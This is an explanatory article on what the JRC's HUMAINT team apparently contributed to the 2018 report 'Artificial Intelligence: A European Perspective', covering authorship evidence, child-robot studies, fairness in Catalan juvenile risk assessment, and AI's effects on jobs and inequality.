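# HUMAINT's contributions to the JRC report "Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective" (2018)

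## The report, the HUMAINT team and the evidence of who wrote what

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission's science service. It advises on policy but does not set it, and has research sites in several countries, including at Ispra in Italy and Seville in Spain. *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective* (2018) is a JRC report of about 140 pages on artificial intelligence (AI) and its likely effects on Europe. Max Craglia, who works at Ispra, edited it. The acknowledgements list 41 contributors, four of whom belonged to HUMAINT ("Human behaviour and machine intelligence"), then a new JRC project on how AI affects the way people think, decide and develop. The acknowledgements don't match names to chapters, so what the four wrote must partly be inferred from citations, subject matter and wording.

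### The 2018 report

The JRC catalogue lists the publication date as 3 December 2018. Many European governments were writing AI strategies at the time. The Commission was preparing a coordinated plan with the member states and had set up a High-Level Expert Group to draft ethics guidelines and policy recommendations.

Chapter 1 of the JRC report acknowledges that hundreds of reports on AI already came out each year, but says that most came from industry or served national interests. It says there was no independent European view that was based on original research and covered more than one policy field. The stated objective was a balanced assessment of opportunities and challenges that would support European action. A disclaimer on the opening page adds that the findings do "not imply a policy position of the European Commission". The proposals are therefore researchers' advice, and a later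 Commission document's resemblance to them does not show that the Commission was carrying them out.

Part 1 (chapters 1 to 5) introduces the technology, compares the United States, China and Europe, and gives China its own chapter because European readers knew less about it. Part 2 (chapters 6 to 13) covers eight perspectives: ethics, law, education, the economy, cybersecurity, computing and energy, data, and the resilience of society. Chapter 14 concludes the report. It leaves out how particular industries use AI, which the JRC reserved for a separate study and for AI Watch, a monitoring service the Commission launched the same month.

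An international editorial board of seven gave comments and support:

- Bob Bishop, International Centre for Earth Simulation Foundation
- Virginia Dignum, Umeå University
- Cosmina Dorobantu, Alan Turing Institute
- Nuria Oliver, Vodafone and Data-Pop Alliance
- Barry O'Sullivan, University College Cork
- Yves Poullet, University of Namur
- Andrea Renda, Centre for European Policy Studies

### HUMAINT and its first workshop

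HUMAINT began in the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies. According to the JRC booklet *Centre for Advanced Studies*, the JRC created the centre in 2016 for research that might otherwise fall outside its day-to-day policy support. A senior scientist leads each project for at most three years, after which the JRC may absorb it into its core work. *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT*, a launch notice from Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, describes a three-year interdisciplinary project in Seville. Gómez, a specialist in music computing, was still recruiting postdoctoral researchers when the notice appeared.

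According to the JRC booklet, the project had three goals: to advance the scientific understanding of human and machine intelligence, to study how algorithms affect human behaviour, and to pass the resulting insights to policymakers. Under the second goal the team paid particular attention to decision-making and to "cognitive and socio-emotional development". It worked on four cases:

- **Criminal justice:** bias and discrimination in the decisions of people and of algorithms, with data on criminological assessments of defendants in Catalonia.
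- **Work:** which tasks AI is likely to change, judged by the cognitive abilities that each task requires.
- **Child development:** how children behave and learn around social robots, at school and at play.
- **Music and culture:** automated recommendation and composition.

The method was to look for what the four cases had in common. In the lecture slides *Assessing the impact of AI in human behaviour*, Gomez (2022) describes the underlying problem as one of balance, because a system that assists people's thinking may also alter their decisions and abilities. Gomez also asks who gains from a technology, who loses, and how the benefits and drawbacks differ between the short and long term.

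The project continued beyond its three years. Knowledge4Policy's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, a Commission web page updated in March 2026, describes it as a JRC team that supports the EU's effort to spread AI while putting citizens' safety and fundamental rights first.

A workshop in Barcelona on 5 and 6 March 2018 signalled HUMAINT's launch, according to *European Commission initiatives to explore regulatory requirements for AI* (2018), a note by UnBias, a British research project on algorithmic bias that took part. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC* lists three tasks for the participants: drawing up a research roadmap, forming a community to work with the project, and looking for joint research between the JRC and outsiders. The roadmap had to cover human and machine intelligence, the possible effects of algorithms on people's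 cognitive abilities and decisions, and needs for evaluation and regulation. The university's participants came from computational neuroscience, medical technology, human-computer interaction, music research and AI, and its former members came from companies such as Telefónica and Pandora.

Three months later, the outcome appeared as a working paper, *Assessing the impact of machine intelligence on human behaviour* (Gómez, Castillo and colleagues, 2018). It collected a short position statement from each expert on the challenges they saw, along with the results of the discussion. Six of its 26 authors also contributed to the JRC report: Gómez, Songül Tolan, Vicky Charisi and Marius Miron of HUMAINT, and two other JRC researchers, Bertin Martens and Blagoj Delipetrev. A seventh, Nuria Oliver, sat on the report's editorial board. This overlap makes it harder to credit any idea shared by HUMAINT's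 workshop and the JRC report to HUMAINT alone.

The workshop paper is a list of things worth finding out. The JRC report came out nine months after the workshop, which gave a team that was still forming time to supply questions, reading and a research agenda, but hardly a body of results. The report's reference list is consistent with this. It contains four works from 2018 that HUMAINT people wrote or co-wrote: the workshop paper, a review of computer singing, a conference paper on young children's musical play, and a framework for judging how AI will affect work. Going by their titles, none of the four measured how people's behaviour changes when they use AI. The team did study how voluntary contact with a robot affected children's problem-solving during its first year, but chapters 1 to 9 cite no such experiment.

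### Grading the attributions

The report lists Gómez and Tolan among the 20 main contributors, and Charisi and Miron among the 21 others. The recommended citation names only the main contributors. Craglia comes first in that group as editor and the rest follow alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate how much each person contributed. The title pages, the table of contents and the first nine chapters contain no chapter credits, and those chapters never mention HUMAINT. The project's name appears in the reference list, in the entry for the workshop paper.

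Possible attributions fall into three grades. "Documented" means the report itself names the person or cites the work. "Likely" means the subject, citations or wording fit HUMAINT people at least as well as the other contributors. "Unsupported" means the only evidence is the list of names, or the evidence favours someone else.

| Part of the report | Possible HUMAINT contribution | Grade |
|---|---|---|
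| Whole report | Gómez, Tolan, Charisi and Miron contributed | Documented |
| Chapter 1, on how little is known about AI's effect on thinking | Use of Gómez's 2018 work | Documented |
| Box 3, on computer singing | Text by Gómez | Likely |
| Section 2.3, on social robots | Text by Charisi | Likely |
| Section 2.4, on evaluation and fairness | Text by the team | Likely |
| Section 2.4 | Text by one particular member | Unsupported |
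| Chapter 8, remarks on children | Text or advice from the team | Likely, but weakly |
| Chapter 9, on the economy | A share by Tolan | Likely |
| Chapter 6, on ethics | Text by the team | Unsupported |
| Chapters 3 to 5, 7 and 10 to 13 | Text by the team | Unsupported |

The first two chapters of the JRC report cite "Gomez et al., 2018" three times, but the reference list has two works from 2018 with Gómez as first author, and no letter after the year distinguishes them. One is the workshop paper, and the other is a review of computer singing that Gómez wrote with Merlijn Blaauw, Jordi Bonada and others. The citation in Box 3 almost certainly refers to the review, because the box is about singing synthesis and its consequences for music. The other two citations fit the workshop paper better. Chapter 1 cites "Gomez et al." for the statement that very little is known about how AI will affect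 the way people think, decide and relate to each other, and Section 2.4 cites the same name for challenges that "different scientists" had discussed.

That leaves two probable uses of the workshop paper. The one in chapter 1 spread furthest. Its statement about how little is known reappears almost word for word near the end of the executive summary, with a mention of jobs added, and again in the abstract in the JRC catalogue. This is the clearest case of an idea with HUMAINT's name attached reaching the most widely read pages, but it does not show who wrote the sentence. Martens and Delipetrev also co-wrote the workshop paper and could have cited it, as could Craglia as editor.

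The evidence that Gómez wrote Box 3 is strong. The box covers a narrow subject on which Gómez had just published a review, and it cites that review. Gómez's slides link to the same review and to demonstrations of synthetic singing. Miron may have helped, but no citation or other evidence connects Miron with this box or any other passage.

Section 2.3 cites no HUMAINT work, so the evidence that HUMAINT contributed to it is the wording. The section describes researchers who design robot behaviours, test them in real-life settings and study the effect on people's "cognitive and socio-emotional development". The JRC booklet uses the same phrase for HUMAINT's aims, and its account of the child-robot studies follows the same steps. The booklet is the later text, since it mentions future projects starting in 2020, so the match cannot establish which passage was based on the other. Still, child-robot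 interaction is Charisi's field, and no other contributor is an obvious candidate. The reference list also contains the paper on children's musical play by Charisi, Cynthia Liem and Gómez, which none of the first nine chapters cites. The entry may be left over from a longer draft.

Section 2.4 is harder to attribute. It calls for better ways to evaluate algorithms and for more research on fairness. HUMAINT addressed both topics, evaluation at the workshop and fairness in the criminal-justice case. But the section's remarks on "black box" systems, whose inner workings nobody fully understands, overlap with chapter 10 on cybersecurity and may come from the people who wrote that chapter. The team probably contributed to the section, but naming Gómez, Tolan or Miron as its author would be guesswork.

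Chapter 8, on education, is more likely to be Ilkka Tuomi's work than HUMAINT's. Tuomi was an outside contributor, and the chapter recommends his 2018 study for the JRC as further reading. However, one passage sounds like HUMAINT, because it calls for research on how children, as distinct from adults, deal with artificial systems. Its opening sentence, on how machines affect "human intelligence and cognitive capacities", also appears in chapter 6, with a cross-reference to section 2.3. Someone evidently moved text between chapters during editing. A contributor could therefore have supplied a paragraph to a chapter written mostly by other people, so authorship cannot be assigned by whole chapters.

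Several contributors had the knowledge to write Chapter 9, which deals with jobs, growth and inequality. Tolan is a plausible candidate, because work was one of HUMAINT's four cases and Tolan co-wrote, with six others, the framework on AI and work in the reference list. Enrique Fernández-Macías is a stronger candidate. He is the framework's first author, and the chapter also cites his earlier studies on job polarisation and the measurement of tasks. He and Martens, another of the framework's co-authors, are both main contributors who did not belong to HUMAINT. Tolan could have written anything from a few paragraphs to a large part of the chapter. A box on digital labour platforms cites "Gomez et al., 2017", which is missing from the reference list. This citation is not evidence of a HUMAINT contribution, because the date is earlier than HUMAINT's first workshop and the name may well belong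 to a different Gomez.

The evidence suggests that people outside HUMAINT wrote chapter 6. The chapter cites work by Lucia Vesnic-Alujevic and Susana Nascimento, both main contributors, on wearable health sensors, the design of technology and public dialogue about ethics. It cites nothing by Gómez, Tolan, Charisi or Miron. HUMAINT was interested in ethical AI, but so was much of the JRC, so this interest doesn't show that the team contributed to the chapter.

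Other chapters show clearer signs of who wrote them. Chapter 3 applies a method that Giuditta De Prato, Montserrat López Cobo and colleagues developed for mapping new industries, and chapter 5 draws openly on Claudio Feijóo's study of China for the JRC. The subjects of the data and resilience chapters match publications by Martens and by Peter Benczur. By late 2018 AI research was spread widely across the JRC, and HUMAINT was one small group among many. A summary of the JRC's first workshop on AI, held at Ispra on 23 May (year not given) with the other sites connected online, records contributions from researchers in different fields and plans for a community of practice on AI and big data.

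Later HUMAINT publications confirm who was in the team, but the available descriptions of them do not establish who wrote what in the 2018 report. *HUMAINT* (Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues, 2021), a booklet on the project, lists Tolan and Miron among its seven authors. Its catalogue entry summarises the project's aims and methods but does not mention the 2018 report. A curriculum vitae that named a chapter would settle the question, as would confirmation from Craglia, who as editor presumably knew who had submitted which text.

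## What the report says about human behaviour and fair algorithms

The JRC acknowledges in chapter 1 that little is known about how AI affects thinking, decisions and relationships. It returns to the subject in section 2.3, on social robots, and section 8.2.2, on learning. Both sections describe effects that AI could have but that still had to be measured.

A social robot interacts with people through gaze, gesture, sound or speech. Section 2.3 gives three reasons why such robots matter. They are getting better at perceiving their surroundings, including complex social behaviour. They have bodies, so they can act on people's environment and may change how people treat each other, both individually and in small groups. People also respond to them with emotion, perhaps even empathy, which could influence human development over time.

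Section 8.2.2 describes three possible effects of AI more generally on cognitive ability. AI can support an ability people already have. If software supplies the specialist knowledge, for instance, general skills that carry over between fields become more important. AI can also speed up cognitive development or make new abilities possible, as with modern microprocessors, which nobody could design without software. Finally, it can make an ability less important or even obsolete.

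The microprocessor example supports only half of the second claim. It shows that engineers achieve more with the software, but not that their own abilities develop faster. Researchers would have to take the software away and test people again to find that out.

Dyslexia illustrates the third effect. Software that converts text to speech and speech to text makes dyslexia matter less in daily life, and automatic calculation does the same for dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers. The JRC sees a clear benefit for the individual but finds the overall result hard to predict, because reading and counting underpin other abilities. It suggests that AI may do more good by helping people overcome the difficulty than by making the skill unnecessary. A pupil could do both, for example by listening to a history textbook and practising reading at another time.

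The JRC wanted more research on children because recent studies had concentrated on adults. Adults have usually learned to do a task before they hand it to a machine, but children may not have, which is another reason to study them. The same section warns that much "personalised" software merely sorts users into predefined classes. A system that predicts well from a pupil's past may work poorly in education, where the aim is for the pupil to change.

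Box 3 applies the question to music. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, had greatly improved synthetic singing. The box predicts that listeners may soon be unable to tell it from a human voice, and that how people make, sell and experience music will change. *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC* (Nativi, Anastasakis and colleagues, 2020) summarises HUMAINT's later work on parts of this, covering copyright in AI-generated music and how the diversity of automated recommendations affects listeners.

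### Experiments with robots and children

Chapter 1 cites one study for the idea that robots can help children with autism develop skills. In *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018) put an autonomous robot in the homes of 12 children aged 6 to 12 with autism spectrum disorder (ASD) for a month. Each child spent 30 minutes a day with the robot and a caregiver, working on emotional storytelling, understanding other people's perspectives and putting things in sequence. The robot also modelled eye contact, according to *Robots help children with autism improve social skills* (Weir, 2018).

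The children became better at joint attention, which means attending to the same thing as another person. *A Systematic Review of Robotic Rehabilitation for Cognitive Training* reports that they showed this improvement with adults when the robot was absent, and that caregivers reported less prompting and more communication. Testing without the robot was a strength of the study. However, the researchers compared the children with their own earlier performance, so half an hour of daily practice with a parent might have produced some or all of the gain. The caregivers also knew about the robot when they reported these changes. The study supports little more than the cautious wording in chapter 1, that robots have "the potential" to help.

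*Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions*, a review of randomised trials, describes a trial by Marino and colleagues that gives firmer evidence because it had a comparison group. All the children had ten sessions of group cognitive behavioural therapy, but only some had NAO, a humanoid robot, as a co-therapist. Those with the robot improved more at recognising and understanding emotions and at seeing other people's perspectives.

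HUMAINT's own experiment was about when a robot should help. Charisi, Gomez and colleagues gave 20 children aged 6 to 11 the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes (*Child-Robot Collaborative Problem-Solving and the Importance of Child's Voluntary Interaction*, 2020). The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *d* disks this takes at least 2^*d* − 1 moves, so 7 for three disks and 127 for seven.

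The experiment took place at a summer camp in a Spanish primary school. Each child had four sessions in a week, the first and last alone and the middle two with a tabletop robot called Haru. Ten children took turns with Haru, which commented on each of their moves and suggested the next. The other ten worked independently and could ask for help. A hidden operator controlled the robot, and the researchers had told the children this beforehand.

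While taking turns with Haru, the first group made on average 12% to 43% more moves than necessary, depending on the number of disks. In the final session, without the robot, they made roughly 160% to 350% more. The children who had asked for help when they wanted it made 45% to 118% more earlier and 60% to 255% more in the final session. Their advantage over the first group in that session was statistically significant (p = 0.038).

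The help seems to have improved performance only while it lasted, but the evidence is weak. Six children in the ask-for-help group did not complete the first session, so they may have been better at the puzzle from the start. The children chose when to move on to more disks, so they did not all attempt the same puzzles. Across both groups, the improvement from the first session to the last was not significant (p = 0.286), and no group practised without a robot. At most, the results suggest that the timing of help matters.

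The experiment is also relevant to another claim in section 2.3, that interaction with robots is so intuitive that it could make AI more transparent and explainable. Before the puzzle sessions, Charisi and colleagues asked the children what several of Haru's behaviours meant. About 71% of the answers were correct. Every child recognised sadness, but only half the answers about the greeting were right. Even when everyone understands a gesture, they learn what the robot is doing but not why it recommends a particular move.

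HUMAINT planned or carried out further work on social robots. Nativi and colleagues mention research on how a robot's accuracy and social behaviour affect people's trust in it, and on cultural differences in non-verbal behaviour.

### Black boxes and realistic tests

Section 2.4, on the algorithms themselves, describes many machine-learning techniques as having "some characteristics" of a black box, while the chapter's summary describes the algorithms behind AI as having all of them. The section's description is more accurate. For example, in logistic regression, a standard statistical method, anyone can read off the weight of each input.

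According to the JRC, black boxes limit scientific understanding, make it harder to recover from adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool the system), and complicate human supervision. Its proposed remedies include more explainable algorithms and wider public understanding of data and algorithms, so that people can challenge a machine's output.

The section also calls for tests in realistic settings that draw on good engineering practice, impact assessments, user satisfaction and business metrics. It does not explain what to do when these measures conflict, for instance when a system satisfies its buyers but harms the people it assesses.

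### What counts as fair

According to section 2.4, a decision is fair if it does not discriminate against people for belonging to a particular group, such as a gender or race. A decision is unbiased if it is not affected by a person's membership of a protected group.

Suppose a bank rejects all loan applicants from certain postcodes and never asks about ethnicity. If 60% of a minority's applicants and 10% of the majority's live there, the rule rejects the minority six times as often. Two neighbours get the same answer whatever their ethnicity, so in one sense group membership has no effect. In another sense it does have an effect if past housing discrimination influenced where people live, because the postcode decides the loan. The definition of "fair" is ambiguous in the same way, since its "because" could refer to the bank's reasons or to the result.

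HUMAINT's later work handles this better. In *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness*, Tolan, Miron and colleagues (2019) distinguish disparate treatment, where a rule uses the sensitive attribute, from disparate impact, where its results affect groups unequally. The bank avoids disparate treatment but not disparate impact. In *Assessing the impact of AI on human behaviour*, Gómez defines bias as a systematic deviation from the truth, fairness as a value judgement and discrimination as a legal concept. By these definitions, the postcode rule could predict repayment without bias and still be unfair.

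Researchers have tried to turn fairness into measurable criteria. The JRC claims that these are "always harmful to one group of stakeholders and beneficial to the other", which makes it hard to agree on a set. There is a real conflict here, but "always" is wrong. Consider a tool that flags people as likely to reoffend, in two groups with different base rates, meaning different shares of people who do reoffend:

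| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Do not reoffend, in total | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

The tool treats the groups equally by two criteria. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 80% of those who reoffend. But among people who do not reoffend, it is four times as likely to flag someone in group A as someone in group B.

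The reason is arithmetical. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. Then:

False positive rate = *s* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first two factors are the same for both groups and multiply to 0.2. The last is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the false positive rates have to differ. The tool could make both rates 20% by flagging another 12 people in group B who will not reoffend. But then only 16 of the 32 people flagged in group B would reoffend, so a flag would indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

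With equal base rates, the formula gives both groups the same false positive rate, so all three criteria can hold together. A perfect tool would also satisfy them, since it would raise no false alarms. The criteria conflict when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Tolan and colleagues cite proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues that several measures of group fairness cannot all hold when base rates differ. Even then, who is harmed depends on what a flag leads to, such as extra support or longer detention.

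### Juvenile justice in Catalonia

HUMAINT studied a real case in which base rates differ and prediction is far from perfect. Tolan and colleagues started with data on 4,753 people who finished a sentence in Catalonia's juvenile justice system in 2010 for offences committed at ages 12 to 17. They focused on 855 whom professionals had assessed with SAVRY, the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth. The assessor rates 24 risk factors as low, moderate or high, notes whether six protective factors are present, and then makes an overall judgement. By the end of 2015, 321 of the 855 had reoffended.

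The researchers trained seven types of machine-learning model to predict who would reoffend. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Basis of the prediction | AUC (best model) |
|---|---|
| Sum of the SAVRY risk factors, no machine learning | 0.64 |
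| Expert's overall judgement | 0.66 |
| Machine learning with SAVRY data | 0.66 |
| Machine learning with demographics and criminal history | 0.70 |
| Machine learning with both | 0.71 |

The models gained a little accuracy but lost fairness. Foreigners who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as Spanish non-reoffenders to be wrongly labelled high-risk. The models that used demographic data were also more likely to classify women as non-reoffenders. These gaps followed the differences in reoffending rates, which were 46% for foreigners and 32% for Spanish nationals, and 40% for men and 20% for women.

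SAVRY did better. The researchers accepted a group's rate if it was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the reference group's, a range that comes from US law and has no legal force in Catalonia. By this standard SAVRY was generally fair, with exceptions. Both the SAVRY sum and the expert's judgement showed disparities for defendants of Maghrebi (north-west African) origin, whose base rate was 55%. The description of expert assessment as "always fair" in the HUMAINT fact sheet in Nativi and colleagues is therefore too generous. It fits the chart beside it, which compares all foreigners with Spanish nationals, but not the more detailed results.

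SAVRY could not satisfy every criterion either. If its error rates are about the same for foreigners and Spanish nationals, the formula above implies that a larger share of the foreigners it flags will reoffend, so a high-risk label would mean something different for each group. The study shows that SAVRY did better on the criteria the researchers chose, but the choice of those criteria needs separate justification.

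The results also suggest that transparency may help less than section 2.4 implies. Seeing how a model works helps people find a problem but does not remove it. Of the two most accurate types of model, logistic regression is easier to inspect, but it was less fair than the neural network when both used demographics and criminal history.

Deleting sex and nationality from the data was not enough either. Models that used only SAVRY data did not include these variables, yet they still exceeded the accepted range for Maghrebi defendants. In one neural network that used demographics and criminal history, the most important input was the province where the defendant lived. The study did not establish whether province was a proxy for nationality, but it is the kind of input described in the postcode example.

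Section 2.4 recommends looking for the causes of unfairness in the training data and its labels. The labels here may be unreliable because they record new arrests rather than new offences. If the police watch one group more closely, that group's recorded base rate will be too high, a model will learn the inflated rate, and the fairness measures will count some of the model's mistakes as correct predictions.

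*Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (2020), a follow-up study with equal contributions from Miron and Tolan, tested ways of reducing the disparities. Some methods made the models rely less on demographics and criminal history, but none guaranteed a fair outcome. More recent research gives little reason to accept unfairness in exchange for accuracy. In *Revisión de alcance sobre la integración*, Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui (2026) reviewed work on AI and juvenile reoffending and found no substantial increase in accuracy. They also warn that good overall performance can hide differences between subgroups.

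### How the claims stand in 2026

The admission that researchers knew very little has held up best for effects that build up over years. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) reports on a workshop of 13 specialists from universities, regulators, civil society and business. It concludes that surveys, interviews and randomised trials often fail to capture how a person's relationship with an AI system develops. It also discusses possible harms, including emotional attachment, excessive reliance and a loss of skill in handling conflict with other people, but such a small workshop cannot show how common they are.

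Pi and colleagues describe attachment to software that remembers past conversations, speaks in a human-like voice and expresses preferences. Section 2.3 discussed emotional engagement in connection with robots, but their account shows that it does not require a body.

A small pilot study points to a problem with AI's effect on thinking that was not foreseen in section 8.2.2. Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, surveyed 23 people at a German university campus, all of whom used ChatGPT. Their most common approach was to think first, search the internet, consult ChatGPT and then process the result further. However, they overestimated how often AI solutions were correct by up to 81 percentage points, and the problem grew as tasks became harder. AI may help people produce an answer without helping them check it.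 Because the study used a small convenience sample, the size of the gap means little for people in general.

The statements about AI's abilities have become outdated much faster. In 2018 the JRC described AI systems as limited to narrow, well-defined tasks. A single general-purpose model can now write software, solve mathematical problems, translate and hold a conversation, and some systems plan and carry out a series of actions for their users.

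Section 2.3 also put general AI several decades away, citing a 2016 US government report on the consensus among private-sector experts, and assumed that it would involve consciousness. This assumption conflates breadth of ability, which researchers can test by giving a system different tasks, with consciousness, which such tests do not settle. Systems have come a long way in eight years towards competence across most intellectual work, so "several decades" looks far too long if that is what general AI means. But their success at these tasks does not test the forecast if general AI requires consciousness.

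## What the report says about jobs and inequality

In chapter 9, on the economy, the JRC relied on economic theory, studies of older technologies and forecasts because AI had spread so little by 2018. It found the research "ambiguous" on growth, employment and wages, and called only the studies of robots "inconclusive".

### From machines to tasks

The chapter starts with an older economic view, in which machines replace some workers but others are still needed to run them. When machines become cheaper, so do the goods they make. People buy more of those goods, firms need more workers, and each worker produces more and can earn more. Employment and incomes have both risen strongly since the Industrial Revolution, which supports this view.

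Some recent trends fit the older model less well. Employment had grown in advanced economies, but the share of income going to wages was falling and inequality was rising. The JRC therefore turned to a newer model, which treats production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines.

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes a displacement effect, when machines take over tasks that people did, and a reinstatement effect, when technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Displacement lowers the share of income that goes to wages, and reinstatement raises it. Automation also has a productivity effect, because cheaper production increases output and therefore demand for workers in the remaining tasks.

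Suppose a product requires ten tasks of equal value and total output is worth 100. People do eight of the tasks, so wages come to 80. Machines then take over two of those eight. Later, a new task for people replaces one of the machine tasks.

| Stage | Tasks done by people | Wage share | Wages if output stays at 100 | Output needed for wages of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80 | 100 |
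| Machines take two tasks | 6 of 10 | 60% | 60 | 133.3 |
| A new human task replaces a machine task | 7 of 10 | 70% | 70 | 114.3 |

After the last step, output has to grow by more than 14% for total wages to pass their old level. Without the new task, output would have to grow by more than a third.

The example assumes that each task keeps a fixed tenth of the value, that firms adopt new technology at once, and that there is only one industry. It also gives total wages but not the number of workers or their average pay, so a rise in the total could mean more jobs, or fewer jobs with better pay.

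Whether output grows enough depends on how much the machines save. If they halve the cost of the two tasks, and wages and other costs stay the same, the same spending buys about 15% more of the product, which is just enough. If they save only 5%, it buys about 1% more, and wages stay near 71 in real terms. Acemoglu and Restrepo call inventions that save this little "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. In their model, these inventions threaten workers more than ones that save a lot.

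The effects occurred together in American farming in the 19th century. As horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread, the share of agricultural income paid in wages fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. But activity moved to industry, which paid a larger share of its income in wages, and that share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Overall demand for labour increased.

The balance has been less favourable in recent decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much each effect added to or took from US wages per head of population:

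| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages per head | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |

The slowdown in productivity did more damage than the shift in tasks. The estimates are indirect. The economists inferred changes in tasks from the part of each industry's change in wage share that wages and capital costs could not explain, counting a fall as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. This method assumes competitive markets, so a loss of workers' bargaining power could be mistaken for automation. However, the economists did check their results against separate measures of automation and new tasks.

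Economists often detect new tasks by looking for new job titles. The JRC, which used an earlier version of this research, also cautioned that a new title may describe a new combination of old tasks.

### Evidence from Europe and from robots

For Europe, the JRC relied on a study by Gregory and colleagues (2018) covering 1999 to 2010. Technology replaced workers there too, but higher demand and spillovers to other parts of the economy created more jobs than were lost. The result assumes that people spend the extra income from capital on goods and services in the same economy. If only the extra wage income returns as demand, the effect on employment is still positive but half as large. The JRC took this difference as an argument for redistribution.

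The US and European data contain little evidence about AI because they start long before it was widely used. Some researchers therefore studied industrial robots, which are easier to count than algorithms. The JRC reports that robots had a negative effect on jobs and wages in the United States. It also cites one study of the EU that found a negative effect and a study of Germany that found the opposite.

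These findings may be compatible. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation raises productivity most where labour is scarce and expensive, as in countries with ageing workforces such as Germany, Japan and South Korea. The same robot could therefore help workers in one country and harm them in another. Even in Germany, wages grew more slowly for the many workers who kept a job by changing occupation within their firm.

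The JRC considered robots a poor stand-in for AI for two reasons. Most robots are used in manufacturing, especially in car plants, so studying them reveals little about services. A robot can also do only one task at a time, whereas many users can run the same algorithm at once. AI could therefore spread faster than robots did, although each use still needs computing power, which is limited.

### Forecasts of jobs at risk

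Chapter 9 cites other researchers' estimates that machines could take over between 9% and almost 50% of jobs. The JRC calls these estimates "excessively alarmist" because they leave out the jobs that AI could create or support and are based on task definitions that are too coarse.

The first objection, that the figures leave out new jobs, applies only if someone reads a count of exposed jobs as a forecast of net job losses. In the worked example, machines take over two of the eight human tasks, so a researcher who had called 25% of the work automatable would have been exactly right, even though total wages could still have risen.

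The second objection is stronger, because the highest estimate, by Frey and Osborne, rated whole occupations. Two people with the same job title may do different work, and one may do much more that a machine cannot. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) notes that estimates based on tasks, such as those of Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, often come out lower. But the JRC calls the whole range "alarmist", including the low estimates that are already based on tasks. Rating whole occupations can also hide risk, since an occupation may look safe on average even if some of its members do mostly routine work.

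The JRC's own criterion for whether AI could replace a task was how routine the task is, though it added that machine learning might also do creative and social tasks if it had enough data. That caveat has proved more accurate than the criterion, because general-purpose models can now do a wide range of work.

### Inequality and the quality of work

Even if employment does not fall, the gains may go to a few people. The JRC gives most attention to job polarisation, in which demand grows for well-paid and poorly paid work while mid-wage jobs disappear. Earlier computer technology replaced many routine tasks in those jobs. The pattern differs between European countries, and the JRC attributes this to their institutions and policies.

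If AI removes jobs faster than people can move to new ones, some people may lose income for years, even if the economy eventually has as many jobs as before. Low-skilled workers usually take longer to change occupation or industry. Research on globalisation found higher costs for women, older workers and people with less education. The share of jobs at high risk varies by 12% between regions of Spain, but by only 1% between regions of Canada.

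AI may also shift income from workers to owners. The chapter describes an extreme scenario from growth theory in which machines do nearly every task but the wage share stays high, because the last human task pays an enormous wage. In the worked example above, one remaining task would earn only 10% of output. The results differ because of how easily one task can replace another. If the last human task is indispensable, machine work becomes cheap and spending shifts to that task. However, few people would earn that wage, and according to a footnote, the redistribution needed would be "truly enormous".

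AI might also reverse polarisation by taking over some highly skilled work, such as reading medical images or sorting legal documents. New tasks that at first need specialists may become standardised and open to others, which would also counter polarisation. The JRC discusses better education, a universal basic income, guaranteed employment and a shift of taxes from labour to capital, with room for local variation. It warns that such policies can reduce total income and that their effects need testing.

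Two boxes cover changes to work other than the number of jobs. Box 7 draws on a qualitative study of European manufacturing by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions. Connected sensors and robots can reduce dangerous and repetitive work, but they can also record everything a worker does. Management by algorithm may speed up the work and leave people little control over it. The JRC acknowledges that there was very little hard evidence on any of this.

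Box 8 is about digital labour platforms, which use algorithms to match workers with customers and to manage the work. They employed few people in 2018, but they matter to the argument because they split jobs into small assignments and often replace employment with self-employment. A driver may do the same task as before but lose paid leave and a guaranteed income. The task model does not capture this change, because a person still does the work.

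### From tasks to cognitive abilities

HUMAINT and its partners then tried to describe more precisely which work AI could affect. They started with *A multidisciplinary task-based perspective for evaluating the impact of AI autonomy* (Fernández-Macías, Gómez and colleagues, July 2018). Songül Tolan, who may have contributed to chapter 9, led the fullest version, *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021). It linked 59 work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 328 benchmarks, the standard tests that AI researchers use.

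The abilities link jobs to AI tasks that otherwise have little in common with them. For example, a program needs memory and planning to play Go well, and many jobs require the same abilities even though they don't involve Go.

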